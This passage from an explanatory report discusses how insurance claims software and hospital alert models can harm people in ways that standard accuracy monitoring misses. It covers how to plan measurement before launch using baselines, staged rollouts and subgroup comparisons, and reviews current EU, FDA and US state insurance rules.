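- Its internal auditors had to check that staff entered data correctly and followed the rules for evaluating claims and updating the program.
- Regulators would review compliance every year until 2015.

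Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and paid $10 million, which Insurance Journal (2010) says went to 45 states. The money was for teaching examiners to monitor claims software, apart from $200,000 towards the lead regulators' expenses. The ban on rewards removes one reason for adjusters to make Colossus's estimates look accurate. But Allstate could have met all these requirements and still underpaid people, because none of them required comparing payments with an independent valuation.

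### Patients who have no alert

In hospitals, side effects may harm the other patients on the ward. Suppose that on the ward of 1,000 patients, each of the 200 alerts takes two extra hours of nursing time, and the hospital hires no more nurses. Nurses then have 400 fewer hours for the 800 patients without an alert, or half an hour less for each. If the share of those patients who fall rises from 2% to 3%, eight more of them fall.

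The eight falls would not change any accuracy measure, because the model predicts septic shock and the overseer counts only septic shock. The ward might still be right to keep the alerts, because they prevent 50 cases of shock. But if the treatment did nothing, the falls would be the alerts' only effect on patients.

The harm could also look like an error by the model. If nurses had less time to notice early signs of sepsis, and cases of shock among the 800 rose from 40 to 48, sensitivity would fall from 56% to 51%. An overseer would probably conclude that the model was missing more cases, even though the alerts had caused the additional cases.

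To detect either effect, the hospital would need to compare whole wards, as in the cluster-randomised trials described earlier, and count falls and other harms among all patients.

Considerable evidence shows that alerts burden staff, but it provides little information about how much this harms other patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed, but these counts don't measure the size of any effect. Frequent false alarms interrupted nurses, who sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off.

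*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a survey of intensive-care nurses, found only weak correlations between alarm fatigue and the reasons nurses gave for missing care. *Impact of PEWS on Perceived Quality of Care During Deterioration in Children* reports interviews about an early-warning score at two hospitals that treat children with cancer. Staff at St. Jude in the United States associated false alerts with alarm fatigue, while staff at UNOP in Guatemala thought false alerts used up resources. A false alert may therefore do more harm in a hospital with fewer specialists to spare, although the interviews recorded staff opinions rather than patient outcomes.

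### Planning the measurement before launch

Organisations can measure most of these effects if they plan to before they switch the model on. They should first write down which harms they will look for. Otherwise, an insurer or its critics can wait for the results and choose whichever measures support their case. Even if the software has no effect, an analyst who tests 20 independent measures at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to change. Halpert and colleagues also think that actuaries should ideally help choose the measures while the insurer is designing the new process.

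The organisation then needs a baseline from before launch, collected in the same way as the data from after it. A baseline alone can't show that the model caused a change, because other things change too. In the 1990s, for example, the spread of airbags and a fall in drink-driving helped lower injury costs while insurers were reforming their claims departments.

Introducing the software in stages helps separate its effects from these. An insurer with 20 regional offices could draw lots to decide which 10 start first. The figures below are hypothetical.

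| | Offices with software: before, after | Offices still waiting: before, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment per claim | $5,000, $4,400 | $5,000, $4,800 | −$400 |
| Handling cost per claim | $600, $700 | $600, $620 | +$80 |
| Closed without payment | 12%, 17% | 12%, 13% | +4 points |
| Upheld complaints per 1,000 claims | 2, 5 | 2, 2 | +3 |

Without the waiting offices, the insurer would have credited the software with saving $600 per claim. The comparison reduces this to $400, or $320 after the additional handling cost. It also suggests that the software led to more upheld complaints. With 1,000 claims in each set of offices, the difference between five complaints and two could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, 10,000 claims in each set would produce 50 complaints and 20, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

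An average can also hide that some people lose much more than others. Suppose a fifth of claimants deal with the insurer in a second language. If their payments fall by $1,200 and everyone else's by $200, the average fall is still $400. Current software could plausibly cause this kind of gap. The American Academy of Actuaries describes systems that look for possible fraud in a claimant's tone and hesitation, but people speaking a second language may hesitate because they are searching for a word.

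The groups should be defined by things that the software can't change. Comparing claimants who have lawyers with those who don't would be misleading if low offers had prompted some claimants to hire lawyers.

Finally, the insurer has to follow claims for long enough, which may mean several years for liability claims. When it negotiates more firmly, disputed claims stay open, and the first claims to close are from people who accepted its offer. Average payments can therefore look low after a year even if the final cost is the same. The waiting offices can adopt the software for new claims in the meantime, but they should keep handling the claims in the comparison the old way until they close.

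### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. This could cover the ECMO example if the model kept learning from deaths its own predictions had caused. It would not cover a fixed model that changes outcomes without learning from them.

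The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use it to look for new risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't require them to estimate what outcomes would have been without the system. In insurance, the high-risk list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it doesn't include software that values car-injury claims.

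The original text applied these duties to most listed systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An overseer who wants to rely on these duties should check which date now applies to the system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly relied on guidance, which doesn't bind manufacturers. Its final guidance from December 2024 lets them get planned updates to an AI device approved in advance if they explain how they will test each change. A draft from January 2025 recommends plans for monitoring performance after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect changes in it, but that request set no policy. None of these documents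 includes a general requirement to estimate what outcomes would have been without the device. A hospital could therefore monitor a device as the FDA suggests and still mistake successful treatment for a failing model.

American insurance regulators are developing a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which 12 states began piloting in March 2026. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) published the fifth draft at the end of August and planned to consider adopting a final version in November. Regulators can use the questionnaire to ask an insurer how many AI systems it has in each part of its business, including claims and reserving. For high-risk models, they can ask how the insurer tests for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination. They can also ask whether it tracks complaints resulting from AI, whether a person reviews decisions, and whether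 it cut staff when it introduced a system.

These questions would help an examiner find several of the side effects described here. But the draft defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. An insurer could therefore leave out a general fall in settlements that it considered lawful. The draft also has no questions about harm to people outside the claim or about what would have happened without the model.

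The quality of the answers will also matter. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence of control. Imsirovic suggested asking for an example of a person challenging a system's result, changing it or stopping the process.

The supplement is optional, and states may add their own questions. A state could ask what the insurer paid on similar claims valued without its software, how it chose those claims, and how many of the claimants later received more. An insurer that introduced its software in stages could answer from its own records.
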